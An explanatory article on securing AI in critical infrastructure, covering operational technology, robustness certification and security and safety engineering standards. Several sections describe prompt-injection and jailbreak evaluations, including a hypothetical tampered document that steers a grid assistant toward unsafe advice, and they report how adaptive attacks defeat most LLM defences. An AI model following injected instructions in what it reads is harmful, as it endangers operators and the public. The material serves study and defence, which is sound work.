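# Securing AI in Critical Infrastructure: How Security Engineering and Machine Learning Research Differ, and Attempts to Join Them

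## What is being protected, and which disciplines have a say?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm the public, such as energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. The companies and public bodies that run these systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) inside them. This includes machine learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and assistants built on large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language. Securing this AI means keeping it working as intended, even when somebody is trying to make it fail, and making sure that a failure hurts nobody. Machine learning researchers, security engineers and safety engineers all work on the problem, but they test for different things and can disagree about whether the same system is fit to use.

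The most widely cited American definition of critical infrastructure dates from shortly after the September 2001 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *critical infrastructure sectors* lists sixteen sectors, including less obvious ones such as dams, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so government plans often depend on their willingness to spend money and report embarrassing incidents.

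Early federal efforts to list vital assets produced inconsistent lists. Policy then shifted partly towards protecting functions, by building in enough redundancy to reduce dependence on any single component. In AI security, someone focused on assets will ask whether an attacker can break the model, while someone focused on functions will ask whether, for example, the power grid keeps running if the attacker succeeds.

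### What sets operational technology apart

Every large organisation runs on information technology (IT), the computers and networks that store and move information. A power station or a waterworks also has operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and move physical equipment. A typical example is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that might open a valve when a tank is full. Supervisory systems above the controllers gather readings from many places and let people in a control room send commands back.

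NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains why treating OT like ordinary IT causes problems. IT components last three to five years, while OT components often last ten to fifteen and whole systems can last more than twenty. A controller from 2006 may well still be running software that its vendor no longer patches. It may also lack the memory for encryption or antivirus software, in which case the best available fix is to put a firewall in front of it.

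Many plants also run without pause. Engineers have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, so they cannot fix a problem by restarting the system, as an office might. Software updates have to wait until both the vendor and the plant have tested them.

Information security programmes usually rank confidentiality first, followed by integrity and availability. Because OT also has physical consequences, its order is safety, availability, integrity, confidentiality. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in a payroll office, but it could be a hazard on a console that somebody needs during an emergency.

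### Four uses of AI

Official guidance on AI in OT is easier to find than evidence of which AI systems are in use and where. The most complete guidance comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), with seven partner agencies. The agencies sort uses of AI by where they occur in the plant, from sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. Predictive models are typically used in the lower, operational layers, and language models in the upper, business layers, often on data exported from the plant. But the agencies list "established and potential" uses in a single table without marking which are which, so readers can't tell from it which uses are already in service.

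Demand forecasting is the most established of the four. An electricity system has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so someone must decide today which power stations will run tomorrow. A forecasting model predicts the load for each hour from the expected weather, the day of the week and past consumption. People still decide which stations to run, and they usually find out within a day how accurate the forecast was. Forecasters used ordinary statistics long before their work was called AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a workshop report that infrastructure providers have used tools for prediction and anomaly detection for many years.

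Anomaly detection is also in use. A model learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when they change. Security teams use it on network traffic to find intruders, and maintenance teams use it to monitor machines. CISA and ASD's ACSC work through a fictional case in which a company wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails, and hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The main risk they list, that staff might replace good equipment too early, is modest. False alarms are a less obvious problem. A detector that checks the generator every hour and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of checks will raise about 88 a year, for a machine that might fail once, and staff would probably stop rushing to check within a few months.

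Operator assistants built on language models are newer, and their status is less clear. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives a hypothetical example of how one could go wrong. A company that runs high-voltage lines buys an assistant to help with incidents and maintenance planning. The assistant looks things up in engineering manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories, and an attacker tampers with one of those sources. With alarms sounding, an operator under pressure accepts an unsafe switching action that looks like ordinary procedure.

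Thapa and colleagues think infrastructure organisations are adopting such tools faster than they are learning to check them. Some of this adoption is "shadow AI", where staff consult a public chatbot about a fault without telling anyone. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and they name no control room that relies on one. A cautious reading for 2025 and 2026 is that language models are in everyday use on the business side, and that an assistant advising on live operations is a pilot unless its owner shows otherwise.

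In automatic control, a model's output controls the machine without a person reviewing it first. NIST describes a rail control centre whose system can stop a train before it enters a flooded section of track. Conventional automation does this with fixed rules. An AI version might use a learned model to judge from camera images whether the track is flooded, and stop the train if it is. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for narrow jobs such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state. For broader uses, the agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, since trouble can escalate before operators notice it, and to keep the ability to return to traditional automation or manual operation.

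### Security, functional safety and robustness

Suppose a waterworks uses a model to set the chlorine dose, and the chlorine sensor begins to read too low. The model then adds more chlorine. Three kinds of specialist could investigate, and each would look at a different problem.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended when its inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or because of an attacker. For example, the sensor may have aged. The river may also have changed after a drought, so that its water is unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call distribution shift. People who work on robustness want the model to give a sensible dose anyway, and they have formal ways to measure whether it does.

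Security assumes a deliberate adversary. Unlike a worn sensor, a person who alters a reading can watch what happens and try something else. So a long record of trouble-free operation, though good evidence about wear, is rather poor evidence about attack.

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps the risk of dangerous equipment failure below a set level, which engineers express in graded safety integrity levels. When a sensor reading is wrong, a safety engineer cares less about why than about whether an independent safeguard will shut the dosing valve before the water becomes harmful. In chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, this safeguard is typically a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the process to a safe state once a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers used to keep it physically apart from the ordinary controls.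 NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, which gives operators more information but makes the separation incomplete.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes all this harder. "AI safety" has several meanings among AI researchers, few of which concern physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC deal with this by stipulating that "safety" on its own always means functional safety in their guidance. Participants in the workshop that CSET reported on described confusion between AI safety and AI security as a practical obstacle, because organisations could not tell how NIST's AI risk framework should fit with its cybersecurity framework.

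The main attacks on a model include adversarial examples, poisoning and prompt injection. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model give a wrong output, such as sensor readings changed just enough that a failing pump looks healthy. Poisoning means tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves, so that the model misbehaves later. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a maintenance ticket, so that the model follows them against its operator's intent.

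The names for these attacks overlap in practice. Thapa and colleagues point out that an analyst could classify parts of their grid scenario as prompt injection, poisoning, supply-chain compromise or deception of the operator. Each label would be correct, but none would explain why a doctored document ended up straining neighbouring parts of the grid.

### Who has a say

Securing that same grid assistant involves many professions because each looks at a different part of the problem. A machine learning researcher would measure how often a doctored document changes the assistant's advice. A security engineer would ask who can edit the documents, and might find that more useful to know than how often the attack works. Control and safety engineers would want to know what the worst possible switching action could do to the equipment, and whether the automatic protection would still catch it. Human-factors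 specialists, who study how people work with machines, would ask whether an operator on a night shift who has accepted the last two hundred recommendations would doubt a bad one. Lawyers and regulators would ask who is answerable for the decision and whether there is a record of it. The operators have to keep the power on with or without the assistant, and they tend to know which written procedures aren't followed in practice.

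Official advice has favoured mixed teams for some time. NIST wants control engineers, control system operators and IT security professionals to work closely together before anyone installs a security product in a plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC add senior leadership, AI experts and vendors. They do not list human-factors specialists or lawyers separately, although their guidance discusses at some length operators overloaded by alarms and AI decisions that an auditor cannot trace. Naming the members of a team also does not settle who is responsible for AI risk, which one participant in the CSET workshop described as a "hot potato" that executives toss around among themselves.

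### Three words for working together

Writers on research methods distinguish three ways of combining disciplines. *A Transdisciplinary Approach to Cybersecurity* (Kesler, 2024), a master's thesis from the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology, collects definitions from Utrecht University and an Oklahoma State University library guide. Each of the three fits a piece of work on AI security, though only the last of these works describes itself that way.

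In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study a subject in parallel but stay separate. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC comes close to this. It tells security teams to include AI in their existing risk assessments, and tells those responsible for functional safety to add the AI's failure states to their existing procedures.

Interdisciplinary work combines approaches from different disciplines into "a new and coherent whole". Thapa and colleagues try to do this in their survey, drawing on research into AI security, industrial control and infrastructure. They replace the usual lists of attacks with linked questions: what new capabilities AI gives to attackers and defenders, how a compromise enters, how it spreads between systems, who is really in control once it has spread, and whether the organisation can respond.

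Transdisciplinary work includes people outside the university. Utrecht defines it as bringing together knowledge "from science and practice". In a more demanding sense, researchers from several disciplines define and solve a problem together with the people who live with it, such as plant operators. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cybersecurity*, a white paper for the Alan Turing Institute in London, Abbas, Michael and colleagues (2023) described as transdisciplinary six workshops held between January and June 2021 with experts from academia, industry, government and non-governmental organisations. They analysed the discussions for themes, compared these with the research literature, and concluded, among other things, that trust in AI systems used in cybersecurity requires diverse participation in their design. The workshops covered AI in cybersecurity generally, not infrastructure specifically.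 They clearly drew on knowledge from practice, but because the participants were experts, it is less clear whether they included the people who live with the problem.

The Oklahoma State definition is looser. It requires only that the work transcend disciplinary boundaries and bridge the humanities and the sciences, which almost any broad-minded project could claim to do, and many do. Kesler observes that the cybersecurity literature appears to use the three words interchangeably, explains the differences between them, and then treats them as one idea for the rest of the thesis. The word a report uses on its cover is therefore weak evidence of how its authors worked. Who chose the problem and who took part in the work are better evidence.

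Kesler proposes a framework called Think, Plan, Do. In the Think stage, a security team identifies its problem, the people with a stake in it, other disciplines that might help, and its resources. In the Plan stage, the team considers other perspectives, sets out goals and likely effects, and looks for solutions. In the Do stage, it acts, reviews the results, revises and repeats. Most of this is standard project management, and little of it is specific to AI, but the framework adds an explicit prompt to ask early on which expertise is missing.

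Kesler illustrates the framework with three imaginary scenarios, one of them about infrastructure. New Mexico's transport department wants electric vehicle chargers along its highways, and the power companies fear that the chargers will give attackers a way into the grid. At a three-day workshop, participants compile the relevant standards, draft a table of known attacks and divide up the work. Six months later the companies are satisfied and building can begin. Because Kesler invented this outcome, the scenario shows how to fill in the framework but cannot show that it makes any grid safer. Drivers are listed as stakeholders but are given no tasks at the workshop, a gap that real projects may share.

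## How do machine learning researchers measure robustness?

Machine learning researchers measure robustness by attacking models themselves. They take inputs that a model handles correctly, search for changes that make it fail, and count the inputs for which they find none. Every search needs rules about which changes are allowed, so a robustness figure means little unless those rules are reported with it.

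### The worst change within a limit

Ordinary training adjusts a model until its average error on a set of examples is low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to this and wrote down what became the standard formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

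In a plant, $x$ might be a set of sensor readings and $y$ the correct label for them, such as "pump failing". $\mathcal{D}$ is the population that such pairs come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $L$ is the loss, a score that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input. The double bars denote the size of that change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed.

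The inner part of the formula describes an attack on the model. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part describes training the model to resist such attacks by finding parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Researchers call this adversarial training.

Researchers measure the size of a change in more than one way. Mądry and colleagues used the largest change to any single number in the input (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), which lets the attacker move every sensor reading by $\epsilon$ at once. Another common choice is straight-line distance (the $\ell_2$ norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, a larger change to one sensor reading leaves less room to change the others.

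Finding the exact worst change is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point within the limit, calculates which direction raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back to the limit if it has overshot, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using the same gradient information would do much better. Their best networks correctly classified more than 89 percent of handwritten digits and 46 percent of small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

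Those two figures are robust accuracies, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly and an attacker then makes it misclassify 190 of those 950, the attack success rate is 20 percent (190 of 950) and the robust accuracy is 76 percent (760 of 1,000).

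An attack may fail on an input only because the attack was weak. A stronger attack could lower the 76 percent, so a figure from testing is an upper bound on the true one. A model is certifiably robust at an input if a proof shows that no change up to some size, the certified radius, can alter its answer. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a proof covering at least that radius. It is a lower bound, because some inputs lack a proof even though no attack within the radius would succeed.

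### Working out a certified radius

Proofs about large networks are hard to produce directly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this problem by wrapping the network in a simpler procedure. The procedure makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If A is the most common answer and B is the runner-up, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their shares of all the answers.

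Now suppose an attacker moves the input by $\delta$. The noisy copies form the same cloud as before, but around a shifted centre. Nobody knows the shape of the regions in which the network answers A or B, so the proof assumes the worst shape that fits the observed shares. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, that shape has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement. Distance along that one direction is then all that counts, and the normal curve gives the rest. A's share falls at worst to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, and B's share rises at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ runs the calculation backwards. A stays ahead until the two shares are equal, which happens when the size of the change reaches

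$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody who knows only these shares can certify a larger radius.

If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the bracket is 2.56, because 90 percent of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations and 10 percent lies below −1.28. Multiplying by $\sigma/2=0.25$ gives a radius of about 0.64.

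Engineers usually standardise sensor readings before giving them to a model, by subtracting each sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The radius is then in standard deviations. An attacker could move one sensor by just under 0.64 standard deviations, or ten sensors by about 0.20 each (0.64 divided by the square root of ten), without changing the model's answer. If a bearing temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the proof covers falsifying that sensor's reading by about 3 degrees, or the readings of ten such sensors by about 1 degree each. It doesn't cover larger changes, which real attackers might make.

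The standard method treats all inputs alike, although some of a plant's sensors may be much easier to reach than others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later variants that certify regions with unequal sides, which would suit such a plant better.

Certification takes extra computing time and reduces accuracy. Because the vote shares are estimates, the calculation has to use a cautious lower value for $p_A$. Even if all 100 noisy copies produce the same answer, the formula supports a radius of only about $1.5\sigma$ at 99.9 percent confidence. A radius of $4\sigma$ takes roughly 100,000 copies. In 2019, one certificate for a full-size photograph took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary prediction from 100 copies. More noise extends the radius but obscures the input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,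 the smoothed model best suited to a radius of 0.5 was right 67 percent of the time and certifiably right 49 percent of the time. For a radius of 2.0, the figures were 57 and 19 percent.

The procedure can also return no answer when the vote is close, which an operator who needs an alarm would be unlikely to count as a success. With 100 copies, it returned no answer for 12 percent of ordinary photographs, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could make this happen far more often.

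### Does a certificate amount to security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. An alarm model that always answered "normal" would receive a certificate for every reading, including readings that an attacker had already altered. So an operator cannot be certain from a large certified radius whether somebody has tampered with a live reading.

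They add that a certificate covers only the kind of change it measures. Suppose the pump model reads 100 sensors. If an attacker shifts all of them equally, a straight-line radius of 0.64 covers a shift of only 0.064 standard deviations per sensor, a much weaker guarantee than it first appears. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where adversarial examples cannot be, and can search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see the certificates.

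Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make buyers complacent about other protections. That prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show a flaw in the mathematics. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had earlier argued for certification on the grounds that a model in a security-critical role must at least resist small, bounded changes, and that a proof ends the cycle in which each new defence is broken by the next attack.

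Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the use of certificates before installation from their use in live operation. Before installation, engineers have test data with known answers, so they can measure certified accuracy, which counts only answers that are both correct and stable. This is a fair way to compare models if the results for failing equipment are reported separately. If only 1 percent of the test readings came from failing pumps, a model that always answers "normal" would score 99 percent overall but zero on the failing pumps. The objection does hold in live operation, where nobody knows the right answer yet.

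### Why attacks have to adapt to the defence

Certificates take a lot of computation and are narrow in scope, so researchers test most defences by attacking them instead. A weak attack can miss flaws that a stronger one would expose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed this by examining nine uncertified defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

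Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, though the adversarial examples still existed. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained together so many calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations, averaged over the randomness, and rewrote the long calculations. They got past six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits the defenders had chosen. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47 percent accuracy on the colour photographs, about what they had claimed.

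An attack like this, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is called an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a bad test. One is an attack that succeeds less than 100 percent of the time even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack is faulty, so its failures are not evidence that the model is robust.

Requiring adaptive tests did not immediately make evaluations reliable. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020, even though the developers of those defences had already used adaptive evaluation. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) credits AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, with making evaluations of image classifiers largely reliable.

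When this kind of measurement is done well, anyone with the model, the test data and the value of $\epsilon$ can repeat it, and researchers can rank defences tested under the same conditions. The test also searches for the worst case within its limits, whereas ordinary accuracy measures typical performance. A utility that buys a fault detector because it is "99 percent accurate" knows how it performs when nobody interferes. If the vendor also states the robust accuracy, the limit and the attack used, an independent tester can try to disprove the claim.

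### When there is no epsilon

Robustness is harder to measure for language models because there is no agreed distance between two pieces of text. Changing one word in a switching instruction, from "open" to "close", reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. An attacker may also write a maintenance ticket from scratch, which leaves no original text to compare it with.

Researchers limit the attacker in other ways, such as where they can place text, what they see of the results and how many attempts they get. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose writing this down as a threat model that specifies what counts as a success, what range of goals the attacker might have, and under what conditions the attack takes place. Without all three, they argue, nobody can tell what an attack success rate measures.

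An attack's success is fairly easy to define when the target is an agent, a language model that acts by calling tools such as an email program or a database. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, has code that checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports three measures on it. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack. Success@N is the share of cases in which at least one of N separate attempts works.

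The number of attempts, N, greatly affects the reported success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if one jailbreak (an attempt by the user to make a model break its own rules) has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 percent in 90 attempts and about 98 percent in 400. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that attempts are independent and have a constant chance of success, but it shows that researchers can honestly report very different success rates for the same system if they use different values of N.

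Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods gave one far more chances to succeed. It reported a success rate of 89 percent for the new method, which had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and 31 percent for the older method, which had one. The researchers also sent unmodified harmful requests to an older open model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and succeeded at least once on 83 percent of the requests. Another study had reported 88 percent for the best of seventeen specialised methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is only a rough guide, but repetition alone clearly accounted for much of the success.

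Another weak point is the judge, usually a language model, which must make a subjective decision about whether a jailbreak has worked. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. Yet the measured success rates are 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for judge error considerably lowers the success rates of several attacks, and recommends collecting several apparent successes before counting a model as broken.

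### What happened when researchers retested the defences

Developers of language-model defences had mostly gone back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some defences added protective wording to the prompt, while others trained the model on known attacks, put a separate detector in front of it, or relied on a secret check. The researchers attacked them with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants. They assumed the attacker had ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all.

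Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was 2 percent with fixed attacks but rose to 96 percent in these tests. For two defences based on prompt wording, it rose from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent. People were still the most effective attackers. On a selected subset of cases, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they tested each one on the tasks its inventors had used.

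A fair objection is that few attackers have such resources. Ma and colleagues therefore tested ten defences against prompt injection with a weaker attacker, who sees only whether an attempt worked and gets six rounds of revision with help from a commercial language model. PIGuard, a detector, blocked every fixed attack. It let through 28 percent of the revised attacks when protecting GPT-4o-mini and 4.6 percent when protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small models. Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker could also see the detector's confidence scores, had reached 71 percent. The attack success rate against PIGuard thus ranges from 0 to 71 percent depending on the attacker, the model it protects and the task, so a buyer can learn little from any one figure.

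Fixed tests can also rank systems incorrectly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4 percent of tasks, depending on the agent, and adapted ones on 31 to 95 percent. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on the fixed test (0.59 versus 2.05 percent), but attackers succeeded against it far more often after adaptation (95 versus 31 percent). Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Sonnet 5 gave a corrupted answer in 41 percent of the relevant cases but took a corrupted action in only 8 percent. The 41 percent is more worrying for an assistant that only advises a grid operator, since the operator may act on the answer.

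These results soon go out of date. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the same defending models resist fewer attacks as the attacking model gets stronger, so a score from last year probably overstates a system's robustness today. The paper also reports that its attack was hard to compare with earlier ones, because few researchers had released versions that others could run. Language models still have no standard attack like AutoAttack, so their tests lack much of the repeatability that made the image tests useful.

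Ma and colleagues had the best results with defences that restrict what the agent may do, instead of trying to recognise a malicious sentence. Three of these, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11 percent on every category of task in the main tests, though several of the same researchers developed ROPE. A fourth, CaMeL, was the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70 to 46 percent. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most 7 points.

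The user's phrasing also affects how often attacks succeed. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 88 percent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. When requests were vaguer, filters did little against adaptive attacks, because an injected instruction can pass for ordinary content. The tests covered banking, travel, shopping and similar office work, not industrial tasks, but "work through the open maintenance tickets" is the kind of request that left the agents most exposed.

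*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models in nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That result would put the leak rate below about 0.02 percent if the attacks were independent and of a fixed kind, but an attacker who keeps learning does not make independent attempts. Secrets are also easy to check for, because a program can search an answer for a known password. Recognising an unsafe switching action in a paragraph of plausible advice would be much harder.

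## How do security and safety engineers judge a system?

Security and safety engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to the components that could cause it. They treat a model as one component among many, and may accept a rather poor one if something else stops its mistakes from causing harm. Both professions would have many questions about the waterworks whose model sets the chlorine dose.

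### A security assessment, step by step

The security engineer first lists what the waterworks must not lose: above all, safe water, a steady supply, and the staff's ability to see and control what the plant is doing. The engineer then grades each loss by its impact. NIST offers sample grades for operational technology, which owners can adapt to their own business. In the samples, a death is high impact, as is a serious outage at several sites that will take a day or more to fix. An injury that makes someone miss a day's work is moderate.

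The engineer next identifies the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted place into one that relies on them. Sensor readings cross one when they enter the model, the dose the model outputs crosses another on its way to the controller, and the vendor's model updates cross a third. At each boundary, the engineer asks who could send something false and what would catch it.

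The engineer then works out who might attack and what access they have. A former employee may still have a working password, while a criminal gang may have to start with an email to the accounts department. NIST suggests judging attackers by their intent, capability and whether they are targeting the organisation specifically. For accidents, it suggests using historical evidence instead.

The engineer ranks risks by combining likelihood with consequence. NIST's sample method rates how likely somebody is to attempt the attack and how likely an attempt is to do harm, each on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If the first is high and the second low, the overall likelihood is moderate. The engineer then combines the overall likelihood with the impact grade, so a falsified chlorine reading may rank above a virus on the billing computers even if the virus is much more likely.

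Controls should come in layers, which security engineers call defence in depth. The waterworks might authenticate its sensor data, limit who can reach the model, and program the controller to refuse any dose above a fixed maximum. NIST also wants assessors to count non-digital safeguards. Nobody can hack a mechanical relief valve over a network, and an analogue gauge can still give operators a true reading when the digital ones are corrupt.

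Engineers then test the system. In a penetration test, authorized testers look for weaknesses in an agreed part of the system and exploit them to show that the weaknesses matter. A red team imitates a particular adversary with a goal, such as changing a water plant's chlorine dose unnoticed, so the exercise also tests whether staff detect an intrusion and respond well. In industrial plants, testers often work on a replica or wait for a planned outage, because even a routine network scan can crash an old controller.

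After that, the waterworks has to keep monitoring the system. NIST notes that a risk assessment typically describes a single point in time, so a new version of the model is a reason to repeat it. To recover from a failure or an attack, the plant also needs clean copies of the model and the controller programs, and staff who have practised dosing by hand. If the storage tanks hold one day's water, the plant has to recover within a day.

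### Zones, conduits and security levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, applies this reasoning to industrial plants in its IEC 62443 series. In Part 3-2, IEC (2020) requires the assessor to define the system and divide it into zones, which are groups of assets based on risk, and conduits, which carry communications between two zones. The assessor must also assess the risk and set a target security level for each zone and conduit, and document the requirements.

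The waterworks might put its office computers in one zone, the server that runs the model in another, the dosing controllers in a third and the emergency shutdown in a fourth. The conduit from the model to the controllers might let through only dose requests. An attacker who took over the model could then request the wrong dose but could not reprogram a controller.

The standard has four security levels, which describe the means of the attacker whom a zone should withstand:

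| Security level | Attacker or event | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | A contractor plugs a laptop into the wrong socket |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills | A former employee tries old passwords |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control | A gang writes malware for the plant's controllers |
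| 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, the same specialist knowledge and high motivation | A foreign state spends a year preparing |

A level therefore doesn't measure the probability of an attack or the damage it would cause. IEC 62443 also distinguishes the target level from the level a product can provide and the level the plant achieves in use. A controller capable of level 3 doesn't give its zone level 3 protection if the installer leaves the factory password in place.

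This scale is hard to apply to language models because it ranks attackers by skill and resources, while prompt injection can work with a few ordinary sentences in a maintenance ticket. The attacker in Ma and colleagues' tests needed only six rounds of revision and a commercial language model. An assessor who treats prompt injection as a level 3 problem, because attacking AI sounds sophisticated, would leave a level 2 zone exposed to people it is meant to keep out.

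Part 3-3 of the series groups technical requirements for control systems under seven headings, including user authentication, restricted data flow and availability of resources. These requirements help protect the server that runs a model. But a waterworks could meet all of them without knowing how its dosing model behaves when one reading is slightly wrong.

### Functional safety and its integrity levels

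Safety engineers have their own general standard, IEC 61508, from which industries such as rail and chemicals derive more specific ones. Marvin Rausand, a reliability engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains IEC 61508 in lecture slides for his textbook. He writes in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that a safety function needs two kinds of requirement. One states what the function must do, such as closing the dosing valve when chlorine exceeds a limit. The other, called safety integrity, concerns the probability that it will do so.

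IEC 61508 grades safety integrity in four levels. For a function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed to show the failure probability is below the band's upper limit, with 95% confidence |
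|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 29 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 299 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 29,956 |

The required level depends on how much risk remains without the safeguard. Suppose the ordinary dosing control fails dangerously once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate a harmful overdose no more than once in 20,000 years. The safeguards together may then fail in at most one of every 2,000 such faults, a probability of 0.0005. If an alarm and a trained operator catch nine in ten of the faults, the automatic shutdown must handle the rest and may fail at most one time in 200, a probability of 0.005, which falls in level 2.

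Multiplying 0.1 by 0.005 is valid only if the alarm and the shutdown fail independently. Rausand accepts a claim of independence only if someone can show that the layers have no potential common cause of failure. If both use the same chlorine sensor, a person who falsifies its reading defeats both, and the combined probability of failure is 1. A safety engineer looking for common causes would normally think of a power cut or a flood, but an attacker can also be one.

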